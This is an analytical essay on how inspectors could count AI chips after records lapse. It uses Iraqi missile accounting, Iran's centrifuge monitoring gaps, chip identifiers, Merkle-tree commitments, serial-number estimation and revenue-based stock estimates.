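Inspectors could check South Africa's weapon parts one by one because the parts were numbered. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq took the same approach on a larger scale to account for more than 800 imported missiles. In Iran, the IAEA has had to track more than 20,000 gas centrifuges and the workshops that make their parts.

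Missiles and centrifuges resemble AI chips more closely than plutonium does. They are separate objects that an owner can move by truck, and making them leaves no physical record of total production comparable to the altered isotopes in reactor graphite. Inspectors therefore can't tell from an empty workshop whether it made a hundred centrifuges or ten thousand. The errors in a missile count also differ from those in a plutonium estimate, because they come from omitting a missile, counting one twice or writing off one that still exists. The main weakness of the comparison is scale, since there are millions of AI chips and nobody could examine each one as closely as inspectors examined Iraq's missiles.

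### The 819 imported missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to check Iraq's declarations and supervise the destruction. Its report to the Security Council, *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), contains its accounts after nearly eight years of work.

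Iraq declared that it had imported 819 Scud-type missiles from the Soviet Union. Inspectors tried to establish what had happened to each one.

| Iraq's account | Missiles | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Used in the war with Iran, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents; other sources confirmed some firings |
| Used in tests, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents; other sources confirmed some firings |
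| Fired in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi data; other sources confirmed nearly all |
| Destroyed under UN supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors were present |
| Destroyed secretly by Iraq, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents; remains of 83 engines |
| Total | 819 | |

The supplier gave the inspectors its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other components. UNSCOM called this information "essential" and found no evidence that Iraq had bought such missiles from anyone else. Because this gave the inspectors an independent total, Iraq could not hide a missile just by leaving it off the list and would have had to invent an account of what had happened to it.

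Iraq had destroyed 85 missiles without telling the inspectors, so they had to look for the wreckage. In 1996 and 1997 they excavated the sites, and laboratory analysis identified engine remains from all but two of the missiles. In November 1997 the commission's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 had been "effectively accounted for".

This result is less exact than it looks. Inspectors had seen the missile or its remains in only 131 cases, 16 percent of the total. For the others they relied mainly on Iraqi documents, which outside evidence supported to varying degrees. If Iraq had overstated its use of missiles against Iran by 2 percent, it could have kept ten missiles. George Robertson, then Britain's defence secretary, repeated UNSCOM's figure in a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard (1999), but thought Iraq might still have concealed a small number. Iraq had made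 some components itself, and might have removed others from missiles before destroying them.

The figure for the Gulf War had the best outside support. The US Department of Defense counted 46 missiles that struck in the Kuwait theatre and 42 that struck in or near Israel, and thought several more had probably failed soon after launch. That is close to Iraq's total of 93. An internal American list had reached about 344 because its compiler entered every variation in the reports as a separate attack. If one report gave local time and another gave universal time, the same attack appeared on the list twice. Serial numbers help to prevent such double counting because they show whether two documents refer to the same object.

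Iraq also gave false accounts of its losses. It first said that several imported mobile launchers had been destroyed in the war with Iran, then that it had destroyed them itself in the summer of 1991. After inspectors disproved this too, Iraq changed the date to October 1991. The supplier had also confirmed how many launchers Iraq bought, and inspectors eventually identified the remains of all ten imported combat launchers.

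Later inspectors may not have UNSCOM's powers, which followed from a military defeat. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), wrote that the authority to go anywhere at any time was unlikely to be a model for future inspections. An equivalent of the supplier's list is easier to get, and for AI chips a foundry's records could serve that purpose.

### Missiles built in Iraq

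The inspectors had much less success with the missiles that Iraq tried to build itself. Iraqi factories received orders in 1988 to plan to produce 1,000, but Iraq maintained that it had not completed any operational ones by January 1991. To check this, the inspectors needed to know how many parts Iraq had made or imported and what had become of them.

The inspectors soon gave up trying to account for the airframes, because Iraq had obtained the parts from too many sources and destroyed them in too many ways. They concentrated instead on engines and guidance instruments, because they reasoned that gaps elsewhere would matter less if they could account for the most critical components. Iraq said it had blown up nearly all its imported engine components in the desert or melted them in foundries. The inspectors asked foreign governments what their companies had sold, and most, but not all, of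 the main supplier countries helped. UNSCOM reported in 1999 that it had not been able to complete the balance for engines.

A small but awkward discrepancy remained over seven home-built missiles, which an Iraqi inventory of destroyed missiles listed alongside the 85 imports. Iraq said they were training missiles, or perhaps only engines, but it had no documents to support this and the inspectors found no remains.

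The inspectors were able to account for nearly all the imported missiles because they had a list of them that Iraq had not written. They could not do the same for the missiles built in Iraq, since the only full production records would have been Iraqi. Inspectors would face a similar difficulty with a country that designed and manufactured its own AI chips.

### Weapons destroyed in secret

Iraq at first concealed two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half its chemical weapons and all its biological weapons, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It later said it had secretly destroyed them in the summer of 1991. It destroyed them partly to hide that they had ever existed, so it had good reason not to leave clear evidence of destroying them. Many items were still unresolved in January 1999.

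| Item | Iraq's account | What inspectors could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional missile warheads | Destroyed in 1991 | No remains of about 50 |
| Missile fuel and oxidiser | 544 tonnes destroyed | No documents for any of it |
| R-400 aerial bombs | More than 1,000 destroyed | About 500, because of how Iraq had destroyed them |
| Artillery shells filled with mustard agent | 550 lost after the Gulf War | No trace of them |
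| VX nerve agent | 3.9 tonnes made | No verifiable evidence for activities in 1990 |

The fuel mattered because Iraq could use it only in Scud-type missiles. Iraq had declared imports of 818 tonnes of the main fuel for 819 missiles, or about a tonne each. The 137 tonnes it claimed to have destroyed secretly would have been enough for more than a hundred missiles, many more than could plausibly have been missing. With good records, inspectors might have been able to use the fuel to detect hidden missiles, but without them the fuel was another source of uncertainty.

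The inspectors similarly asked for records of the parachute tail sections for R-400 bombs, which would show the maximum number of bombs Iraq could have made. Iraq supplied the information, but as of January 1999 inspectors still had to check it in the field.

Iraq argued that the mustard shells no longer mattered because their contents would have degraded long ago. But inspectors found a dozen similar shells at a former storage site, and the mustard was still 94 to 97 percent pure when they sampled it in 1998. The owner of missing AI chips might likewise say they were too old or worn out to be useful, and inspectors would need evidence for that too.

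Iraq's record of the weapons it had used in battle was also doubtful. In July 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi document indicating that the country had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document away and did not return it. If the document was right, Iraq should have had about 6,000 more bombs at the end of the war than the inspectors had assumed, even if every later entry was correct.

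Iraq's biological weapons were even harder to account for. Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme until July 1995, and its later declarations were so incomplete that UNSCOM saw no firm basis for either side of a material balance. Iraq had also destroyed its VX along with the relevant records. UNMOVIC (2005) concluded that this had eliminated physical evidence and left "serious uncertainties" about how much Iraq had made. VX and anthrax were still among 30 unresolved issues in March 2003, according to UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles, to give UN VX and anthrax* (2003). Iraq was then preparing a proposal to verify the quantities it had destroyed twelve years earlier.

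### What investigators found after 2003

Some governments had treated these gaps as evidence of hidden weapons. *Claims and evaluations of Iraq's proscribed weapons*, a compilation of official statements, quotes the US State Department as arguing in September 2002 that discrepancies identified by UNSCOM suggested Iraq had kept a small force of Scud-type missiles. It also quotes a British government dossier from that month, which cited intelligence and put the number at up to 20.

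After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no evidence that Iraq had kept any such missiles after 1991. It also concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons stockpile in 1991, though investigators found some old, abandoned chemical munitions. The Iraq Survey Group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question* describes recovered papers that list serial numbers for all 819 missiles, apparently from Iraqi officials' own attempt to account for them. Iraq reportedly never showed the papers to the UN, and it is unclear why, since they might have supported its case.

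The unresolved items had been weak evidence of a hidden stock. Inspectors would have found neither remains nor reliable records of destruction if Iraq had kept the weapons, but they would often have found the same if Iraq had destroyed them secretly and burned the paperwork. The size of a gap didn't indicate whether weapons remained, either. Five hundred bombs, for example, were unaccounted for because explosions had left little to count.

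The inspectors were right not to accept Iraq's word. They had done so before, and had to withdraw some of their favourable conclusions when documents emerged in August 1995, after the defection of a senior official, Hussein Kamel. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that they either prove it still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the most important information. Requiring Iraq to prove its compliance was a sensible way to decide whether it had met its obligations, but a state can fail to prove that it destroyed items it really did destroy.

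The same applies to AI chips that an owner reports as scrapped. Inspectors could witness the chips' destruction or collect the serial-numbered remains at the time, but they might be unable to reconstruct the destruction later.

### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges

Iran accepted unusually close monitoring under the nuclear deal it signed with six world powers in 2015. The IAEA checked Iran's uranium and also monitored the workshops that made two critical centrifuge parts, rotor tubes (the cylinders that spin) and bellows (flexible joints between sections of a rotor). By counting these parts, the agency could estimate how many centrifuges Iran was able to assemble, including any it never installed.

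This arrangement ran from January 2016 until 23 February 2021, when Iran stopped implementing the deal. The cameras kept running, and Iran stored their recordings under IAEA seal so that inspectors could watch them if the deal resumed. But an apparent attack on a component workshop at Karaj in June 2021 destroyed one of the four cameras there. Iran removed the others, and the footage from the destroyed camera was still missing in early 2022, according to a Reuters report carried by Sawt Beirut International. The IAEA did not install replacement cameras there until December 2021, and could not be certain that Iran had made no parts at the workshop in the meantime.

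In June 2022 Iran told the IAEA to remove its remaining equipment, including 27 cameras. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), one of a series of IAEA reports with the same title, states that the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings if the cameras were back within three to four weeks. A longer interruption, it adds, would require much stricter measures.

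Iran did not allow the cameras back. The IAEA's September 2022 report listed what the agency would need to re-establish its knowledge:

- all of Iran's records of the relevant activities;
- evidence that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate;
- additional inspection measures, including those under the Additional Protocol.

Even with all of these, the agency expected "considerable challenges" in confirming the number of centrifuges. By November the monitoring gap had reached five months, and the IAEA warned in its next report that a new baseline would take considerable time and would become more uncertain as the gap lengthened. The agency could eventually establish a baseline for future monitoring, but it could not rule out that Iran's activities had changed significantly during the gap.

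By September 2025, the IAEA had reported in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the production and inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and would not be able to restore it.

Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors still had regular access to Iran's main enrichment plants, and they reported more than 20,000 installed centrifuges in 125 cascades. Iran International reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, put the number at about 22,000. The uncertainty was mostly about machines that Iran had built but not installed. The agency could no longer see how many parts the workshops made, or how many stored centrifuges Iran used to replace broken ones. If Iran had secretly built 1,000 extra machines, about 5 percent of the number installed, it could have filled six of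 the 166-machine cascades it used at its underground plant at Fordow.

UN inspectors did not monitor Iraq's missile imports in the 1970s and 1980s, but they later accounted for almost all of the missiles because the seller had its own list. In Iran, inspectors monitored the centrifuge workshops for five years, but when the monitoring stopped, they had no equivalent list of home-built centrifuges to fill the gap. For AI chips, years without monitoring may therefore do less damage to a later count if someone other than the owner recorded what the owner received.

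### After the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which made it harder to count Iran's centrifuges later. The attacks destroyed two buildings at Karaj and hit a centrifuge workshop at Isfahan and a building at the Tehran Research Center where Iran made advanced rotors. In 2022 the IAEA left its cameras and their recordings under seal at the Tehran center and at two Isfahan workshops, and some of those recordings may no longer exist.

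In November 2025 the IAEA's governing board asked for regular information on Iran's centrifuge inventories. The agency replied in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) that it could not provide any because it had had no access to the relevant workshops since February 2021. It gave the same answer in June in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

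The agency was also asking to inspect a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran had declared at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. It offered to start by examining the design information in Tehran. In November 2026 it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Uncertainty about spare centrifuges could matter most here, because inspectors cannot say how many machines might have been available for a plant they have never seen.

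The IAEA has also lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium, but it had much better figures to start with. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms when the attacks began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, of which it had verified 432.9 kilograms. If inspectors return, they can compare what they find with these figures. The agency calls this loss urgent, but it has not said that it cannot restore its knowledge of the uranium, as it has said of the centrifuges.

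Iran could attribute a shortfall in either uranium or centrifuges to the bombing. Excavation might help test such a claim, since Iraqi missile engines were still identifiable five or six years after their destruction. Inspectors could search the ruined halls for the remains of the 20,000 installed centrifuges, but the wreckage would not show how many others Iran had built and stored elsewhere.

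## Physical traces and identifiers of AI chips

AI chips leave evidence in the factories that make them, in the buildings that house them and in scrap. Most of this evidence helps with only one of the three questions in a late count: production, location or use.

| Evidence | How many were made | Where they are | What they did | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry equipment and materials | Loose upper limit | No | No | The same machines make phone processors |
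| Foundry wafer records | Yes, if complete | No | No | Only the foundry knows what it has kept |
| Packaging and memory supply | Closer upper limit | No | No | Depends on suppliers' records |
| Buildings, power and cooling | Roughly, at large sites | Yes, at large sites | Very little | Small sites look ordinary |
| Wear in used chips | No | No | Running time at best | No established method |
| Scrap | No, only losses | Rules out some chips | No | Destruction can remove the identifier |

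### Factories and their suppliers

A chip factory's equipment limits how much it can produce. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate this limit from the factory's floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines, so its sales records would show which factories to examine. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible at present because it would have to be so large and complex. Nuclear inspectors can't assume the same of enrichment plants, since they have yet to see Iran's fourth.

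The limit is loose, however, because AI chips use only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers. An inspector who assumed they used every wafer would overestimate AI chip output about ninefold.

Baker describes more direct ways to measure production, such as instruments on the chip-making machines, checks on material purchases, and permanent monitors at the factory exits. The instruments and monitors have to be in place while the factory is running, so inspectors who arrived years later would have only the purchase records, and a foundry buys much the same materials for AI chips as for other advanced chips.

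Packaging and memory give a closer limit on the number of chips. Each model of AI chip needs a fixed number of high-bandwidth memory stacks, so dividing the number of stacks sold by the number per chip gives the most chips anyone could have assembled. UN inspectors tried the same approach with the tail sections of Iraq's R-400 bombs. But this evidence is again a supplier's sales record, and nothing physical remains at a memory factory to show how many stacks it shipped five years ago.

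### Buildings, power and cooling

Data centres are the easiest evidence to see from outside. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which their owners have to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of three sizes, assuming each H100-equivalent uses about one kilowatt.

| Capacity (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very, on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
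| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air conditioners | 43 percent of US commercial buildings have them |

The largest of the three stands out because cooling towers usually belong to much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. The smallest fits in a 12-metre shipping container. A million missing H100e in one place would draw about a gigawatt, which would be very hard to hide, but the same chips could be split among 10,000 containers.

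Consistent with this, an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. However, four is a tiny sample, and none of the owners was trying to hide. Wasil and colleagues list ways to hide a data centre, such as building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant. The 10-megawatt threshold also corresponds to 10,000 H100e only for chips like the H100. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a site small enough to escape notice can hold more capacity every year.

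Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. An investigator would have to rule out many such sites to find one hidden cluster.

So far, the largest public effort to catalogue big AI data centres has used building permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that house about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. It included only large and visible sites, so a government with more resources could do better. In a late count, archived satellite images could show when an owner built a site and extended its cooling, even if the owner had since emptied it. They would not show how many chips had been inside or where the chips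 went.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so a violator might not need a large building. Scher and Thiergart think several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

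None of this reveals much about what the chips did. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial calculations, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate. Classifiers that also use data on network traffic and processor activity have identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but they were tested in cooperative cloud environments, not against owners who disguised their work. They also need detailed readings taken while the chips were running, so a late investigator could use them only if the operator had kept the logs. Otherwise, the investigator would have to rely on billing records, which cloud companies keep but private owners may not.

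### Used and scrapped chips

Transistors slow down slightly with age, so a laboratory might be able to tell a heavily used chip from a new one. There seems to be no established way to estimate an AI chip's running hours from this slowdown, which would also depend on temperature and voltage. The H100 also has built-in counters for operations, memory accesses and power. Ansari considers these weak evidence against a determined cheat, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the chip's firmware. Even an accurate counter would record only one chip's activity, and inspectors would first have to find that chip.

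Failure rates can help inspectors test an owner's claimed losses. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the owner of 100,000 chips would replace about 900 in two years. If the owner claimed that 10,000 had failed, inspectors would have good reason to ask for the remains.

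This is only a rough check. The study's failure rate amounts to about five chips a year at one site, and harsher conditions or older chips could make it much higher. Owners also discard working chips when newer ones become cheaper to run, and a failure rate can't show whether they did.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility. Baker proposes either having inspectors watch chips being destroyed or requiring owners to store old chips until they are obsolete. These measures would not cover chips that owners scrapped before an agreement. A chip that a recycler has shredded and melted for its metals is no longer recognisable, unlike Iraq's buried missile engines. A receipt for a ton of old circuit boards would not show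 which chips were on them or whether the chips still worked.

### Why no trace grows with output

The changes in reactor graphite build up as the reactor produces plutonium. An equivalent for chips would be a permanent part of a factory that changed by the same small amount each time an AI chip was made, but not when other products were made.

Chip factories don't appear to have a part that physically records how many AI chips they have made. Lithography machines expose wafers for phone processors and AI chips in the same way, and technicians replace worn components. A machine might count its exposures, but that count would be a digital record that someone could have altered. Further along the supply chain, packaging equipment doesn't retain a sample of each product, and a server hall looks much the same whether it has held one generation of chips or three.

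Electricity use is the closest equivalent to the traces used in nuclear archaeology, because a data centre's total consumption grows with every hour of computing. Wasil and colleagues note that analysts could use it to estimate the number of operations performed. But total consumption doesn't reveal the number of chips. A site that used 175 gigawatt-hours might have run 10,000 H100s for two years or 20,000 for one. Records of peak demand could distinguish the two cases, but if the power company had deleted its records, the building would contain no trace of the energy used.

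Environmental sampling is another nuclear method that would be hard to adapt to AI. Inspectors wipe a cloth over surfaces in a suspect building, and a laboratory looks for particles of nuclear material that the state's declaration doesn't explain. This can expose past enrichment even after the operators have removed the centrifuges. Baker noted that AI has no obvious counterpart. An empty server hall might still have heavy power cables and cooling pipes, but these would not prove that it had held AI chips rather than ordinary servers.

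Baker made this observation in 2023, and later work has compared the two fields in more detail. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for counterparts in AI development and computing hardware to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, and discussed three of them at length.

| IAEA tool | Proposed AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
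| Database of open-source information | Public database of news, company announcements, patents and hardware shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by AI developers, such as summaries of computing use | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The hardware list would be the most useful of these for a chip count. Krawec calls the idea "conceptually sound" but rates it low, mainly because no international body has the authority to demand such a list. Data centre operators could presumably compile one if required. But the list would describe the hardware present on a given day, so it would do little to help reconstruct what the operator had owned earlier.

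No published work on AI verification appears to compare nuclear archaeology explicitly with late chip counting. The claim that chips leave no equivalent of fluence is therefore an inference from how factories and data centres work, and nobody seems to have tested it. An engineer who knew a packaging line well might find a trace that outsiders have missed, as Fetter found one in reactor steel.

### Identifiers in the silicon

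The lack of a cumulative trace matters less if inspectors can count the chips themselves. Many have an individual mark that lasts as long as the chip does.

The mark is called an electronic chip ID, or ECID. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, explains that a 2013 industry standard, IEEE 1149.1, defines it. An ECID typically encodes the production lot, the wafer within the lot, and the position of the die (the individual piece of silicon) on the wafer. The factory writes it into one-time fuses while testing the wafer, before packaging. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package.

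ECIDs are hard to alter, especially on thousands of chips at once, so they are better evidence than the serial number on a server's label, which is easy to reprint. But ECIDs take more effort to read, because the inspector needs access to the board.

Two inspectors in different places can compare ECIDs to tell whether they have seen the same item, which they could not do by measuring graphite or tails. If an owner moved chips from one data centre to another between visits, the same ECIDs would appear in both inspections. An ECID also identifies the wafer a chip came from, but not who bought the chip or what it computed.

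### A commitment to the production list

If TSMC has kept a list of the identifiers of every AI chip it made, inspectors could in principle compare it with the chips that owners declare. But someone might alter the list before inspectors use it. Cankaya, who works on AI verification at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a case from August 2025, when Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of trade secrets. Investigators found that they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from the company's screens. Cankaya argues that insiders with such access might also be able to delete chips from a production database on behalf of smugglers or a government.

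The proposed remedy is a cryptographic commitment, which would work as follows.

1. TSMC gathers the identifiers of the chips it has already made.
2. It calculates a hash of each entry, the kind of short code that Reistad and colleagues published for their reactor file.
3. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one code is left. The structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last code is its root.
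4. It publishes the root and keeps the list secret. Outsiders learn neither the identifiers nor how many there are.
5. Whenever it adds a batch of new chips, it publishes a new root.
6. If a dispute arises, cleared inspectors see the list and recalculate the root. If anyone has added, removed or changed an entry since publication, the result will not match.

The tree also lets TSMC prove that one chip is on the list without revealing the others. TSMC would disclose that chip's entry and the neighbouring hash at each level, which comes to about 25 hashes for a list of 20 million chips. Web browsers already rely on logs with the same structure to check security certificates, and Cankaya notes that these logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

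The evidence that TSMC has such a list is weaker than Cankaya's title suggests. The ECID standard is public, but Cankaya infers the rest. He writes that TSMC has the record "in all likelihood", because any modern foundry needs identifiers to trace faults and measure how many good dies each wafer yields. This is a sensible reason to believe that TSMC marks its dies and records the marks at the time, but it is less convincing as evidence that the company has kept every record for years in a form that someone could still match to finished products.

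Inspectors could not count AI chips from a complete list of dies alone, because some dies fail testing and some AI chips combine two large dies in one package. They would need the packaging records to know which dies went into which product. Even then, they would lack a list for chips from other foundries, including those in China.

A commitment would also not prove that the list was true when TSMC made it. Cankaya calls the threat of an originally false list "somewhat contrived", because a government would have had to arrange secret production before it had much reason to, without any whistleblower revealing it. This argument is fairly persuasive for chips from the early 2020s, but it weakens with each year that TSMC waits, since governments now have obvious reasons to want unrecorded chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that governments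 may be able to make companies under their jurisdiction falsify records. Because publishing a root costs almost nothing, there is a strong case for doing it early even if the list turns out to have gaps.

A nuclear material balance can leave it unclear whether missing material ever existed. But if a million identifiers on a foundry's accurate list matched no declared chip, each would belong to a real chip. Many of those chips might be in landfill, but inspectors would know which ones to ask about and could begin with the first company that received them. Cankaya accepts that tracing the chips from there is the harder part. One published scheme would have each company in the supply chain add a digital signature when it passed a chip on, but nobody can add those signatures to past sales.

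### Estimating a total from serial numbers

Where the manufacturer refuses to share its list, a small sample of serial numbers can sometimes replace it. Allied analysts in the Second World War used numbers from captured German tanks to estimate how many the factories were making. If a factory numbers its products from 1 upwards, and analysts see k of them at random with a highest number of m, then the estimated total N is

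N ≈ m + m/k − 1

If the highest of k random numbers is m, they divide the range up to m into gaps with an average length of about m/k. The last product is probably about one more gap beyond m. With 20 chips and a highest number of 95,000, the average gap is 4,750 and the estimate is about 99,750. The standard error is about 5 percent, or 5,000 chips. The total can't be less than 95,000, and if it were more than about 110,000, a random sample of 20 would have less than a 5 percent chance of having no number above 95,000.

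This is about as accurate as the graphite estimate at Trawsfynydd and takes far less work. A sample of 100 serial numbers would cut the error to about 1 percent.

The formula assumes that the numbers run in sequence, which is doubtful for AI chips. An ECID records a chip's manufacturing coordinates, not its place in a running count. Analysts could try the same calculation on lot numbers, but if the foundry numbered every customer's lots in one series, the result would be an estimate of the foundry's entire output. Serial numbers on finished boards might work better, as long as the manufacturer had not skipped numbers or started new series. A government that expected foreign analysts to try this could have its chip-makers assign numbers at random.

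The sample must also be random, with every chip equally likely to appear in it. Hidden chips never appear, and their effect on the estimate depends on which chips are hidden. Suppose a factory made 100,000 chips and its government hid 10,000 of them. If the hidden chips' serial numbers were scattered through the series, a sample of the other chips would still give an estimate near 100,000. Inspectors who had been shown only 90,000 chips would have some reason to ask about the rest, and with a sample of 100 they could be confident that chips were missing. If the government instead hid the last 10,000 chips made, no serial number in the sample would be above 90,000, and the estimate would closely match the false declaration of 90,000. A secret cluster might well come from a single late order, so the method could realistically fail this way.

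Serial numbers also give an estimate of a factory's output, not of an owner's stock. A company that bought 5,000 chips would have numbers from across the series. The method is therefore most promising for estimating how many chips a country makes itself, if analysts can buy some of those chips on the open market or obtain them from several unrelated users.

### Random checks of declared chips

Once an owner has submitted a list of chips, inspectors don't need to examine them all. Baker describes a procedure in which they choose identifiers at random from the list, the operator produces those chips, and the inspectors confirm that each is present. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, the chance that n checks will find at least one gap is

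1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of listed chips missing | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | About 300 |
| 0.1 percent | About 3,000 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock, so inspectors could test a list of a million chips almost as easily as one of 50,000. Small absolute numbers of missing chips take more checks to detect. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 16 chips were missing from a list of 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 17,000 entries. Sixteen H100s is the smallest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would monitor.

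The operator might also present fake equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server company Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works and using printed serial numbers only as a first screen. An inspector can then power on a chip and confirm its identity with a cryptographic key stored inside it.

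They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had moved the chips abroad would struggle to meet the deadline. Baker adds that data centres may have to keep each chip for a minimum period, because otherwise an operator could always claim to have just shipped the one inspectors asked for.

All these checks require a record of which chips should be where, and such records are incomplete. Avellar and Grunewald explain that US export filings show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now, and that US record-keeping rules do not generally require inventory logs. However, one class of approved foreign data centres must keep logs and report twice a year. Without a record, an inspector might still notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips a company bought, but could not say which chips were missing.

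Random checks can test whether a declaration is correct but not whether it is complete, because a chip that the owner left off the list can't be selected. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Even if every declared chip passed its check, either figure could be true.

Inspectors can partly make up for this by starting from the chips instead of the list. Baker suggests that they also count the chips in a server room, read the identifiers of some they choose themselves, and look those up on the list. This would expose undeclared chips mixed in with declared ones. Other inspectors would watch the exits to stop the operator from moving chips during the visit. Neither test would cover chips in an undeclared building, and inspectors could learn of those only from someone else's records, a search or an informant.

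## Estimates of chip stocks from sales, components and smuggling cases

Analysts don't have access to foundries' production lists, so they have to estimate the world's stock of AI chips from public records. Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimates, using company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. Most of these records are less than five years old, and the companies can still correct a wrong figure. These estimates therefore give some idea of how well outsiders can count chips under good conditions, before records start to disappear.

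### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but seldom discloses how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI estimates the number in five steps:

1. Start with the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division and keep the part from computing products, leaving out networking equipment.
2. Subtract the 1 to 5 percent that comes from software and cloud services.
3. Divide the rest among Nvidia's chip models, mainly using what its executives have told investors about each model's share.
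4. Estimate the average price of each model from news and analysts' reports.
5. Divide each model's revenue by its price.

The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip in early 2022, is a simple example because almost no newer models contributed to the revenue. The calculation below runs from 31 January, when Nvidia's fiscal year began, to 31 March, and assumes revenue was spread evenly over the year.

| Step | Result |
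|---|---|
| Data-centre revenue for the fiscal year | $15.0 billion |
| Computing products, about 75 percent | $11.3 billion |
| First 60 days of 364 | $1.86 billion |
| Hardware, about 97 percent | $1.81 billion |
| A100s, nearly all of the hardware | $1.81 billion |
| Divided by a price of about $12,250 | 147,500 chips |

The full model repeats the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from a range. For the same two months, Epoch AI estimates 147,645 chips, with a 90 percent range of 113,423 to 191,482. For April to June, the first complete quarter in the data, it estimates 226,324, with a range of 173,378 to 293,623.

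Most of this uncertainty comes from the price per chip, which could have been from $10,000 to $15,000. In the simplified calculation, the lower price gives about 181,000 chips and the higher one about 120,000. Adding up several quarters doesn't reduce the uncertainty much, because an error in the assumed price shifts every quarter's estimate in the same direction, just as a wrong cross section shifts the estimate for every reactor. Later estimates have narrower ranges because there were more reports of what buyers paid. For the third quarter of 2024, the estimate for Nvidia's H100 and H200 is 791,000 chips, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000.

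Epoch AI works out Google's stock of TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design the chips, manages their production and sells them to Google. It estimates how much of that revenue came from Google and what each chip sold for. To get the price, it adds up the cost of a TPU's parts and assumes that Broadcom earns a profit margin of 50 to 65 percent. This gives about $12,000 for the TPUv7, whereas one research firm put the price at $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would have bought 50 percent more chips.

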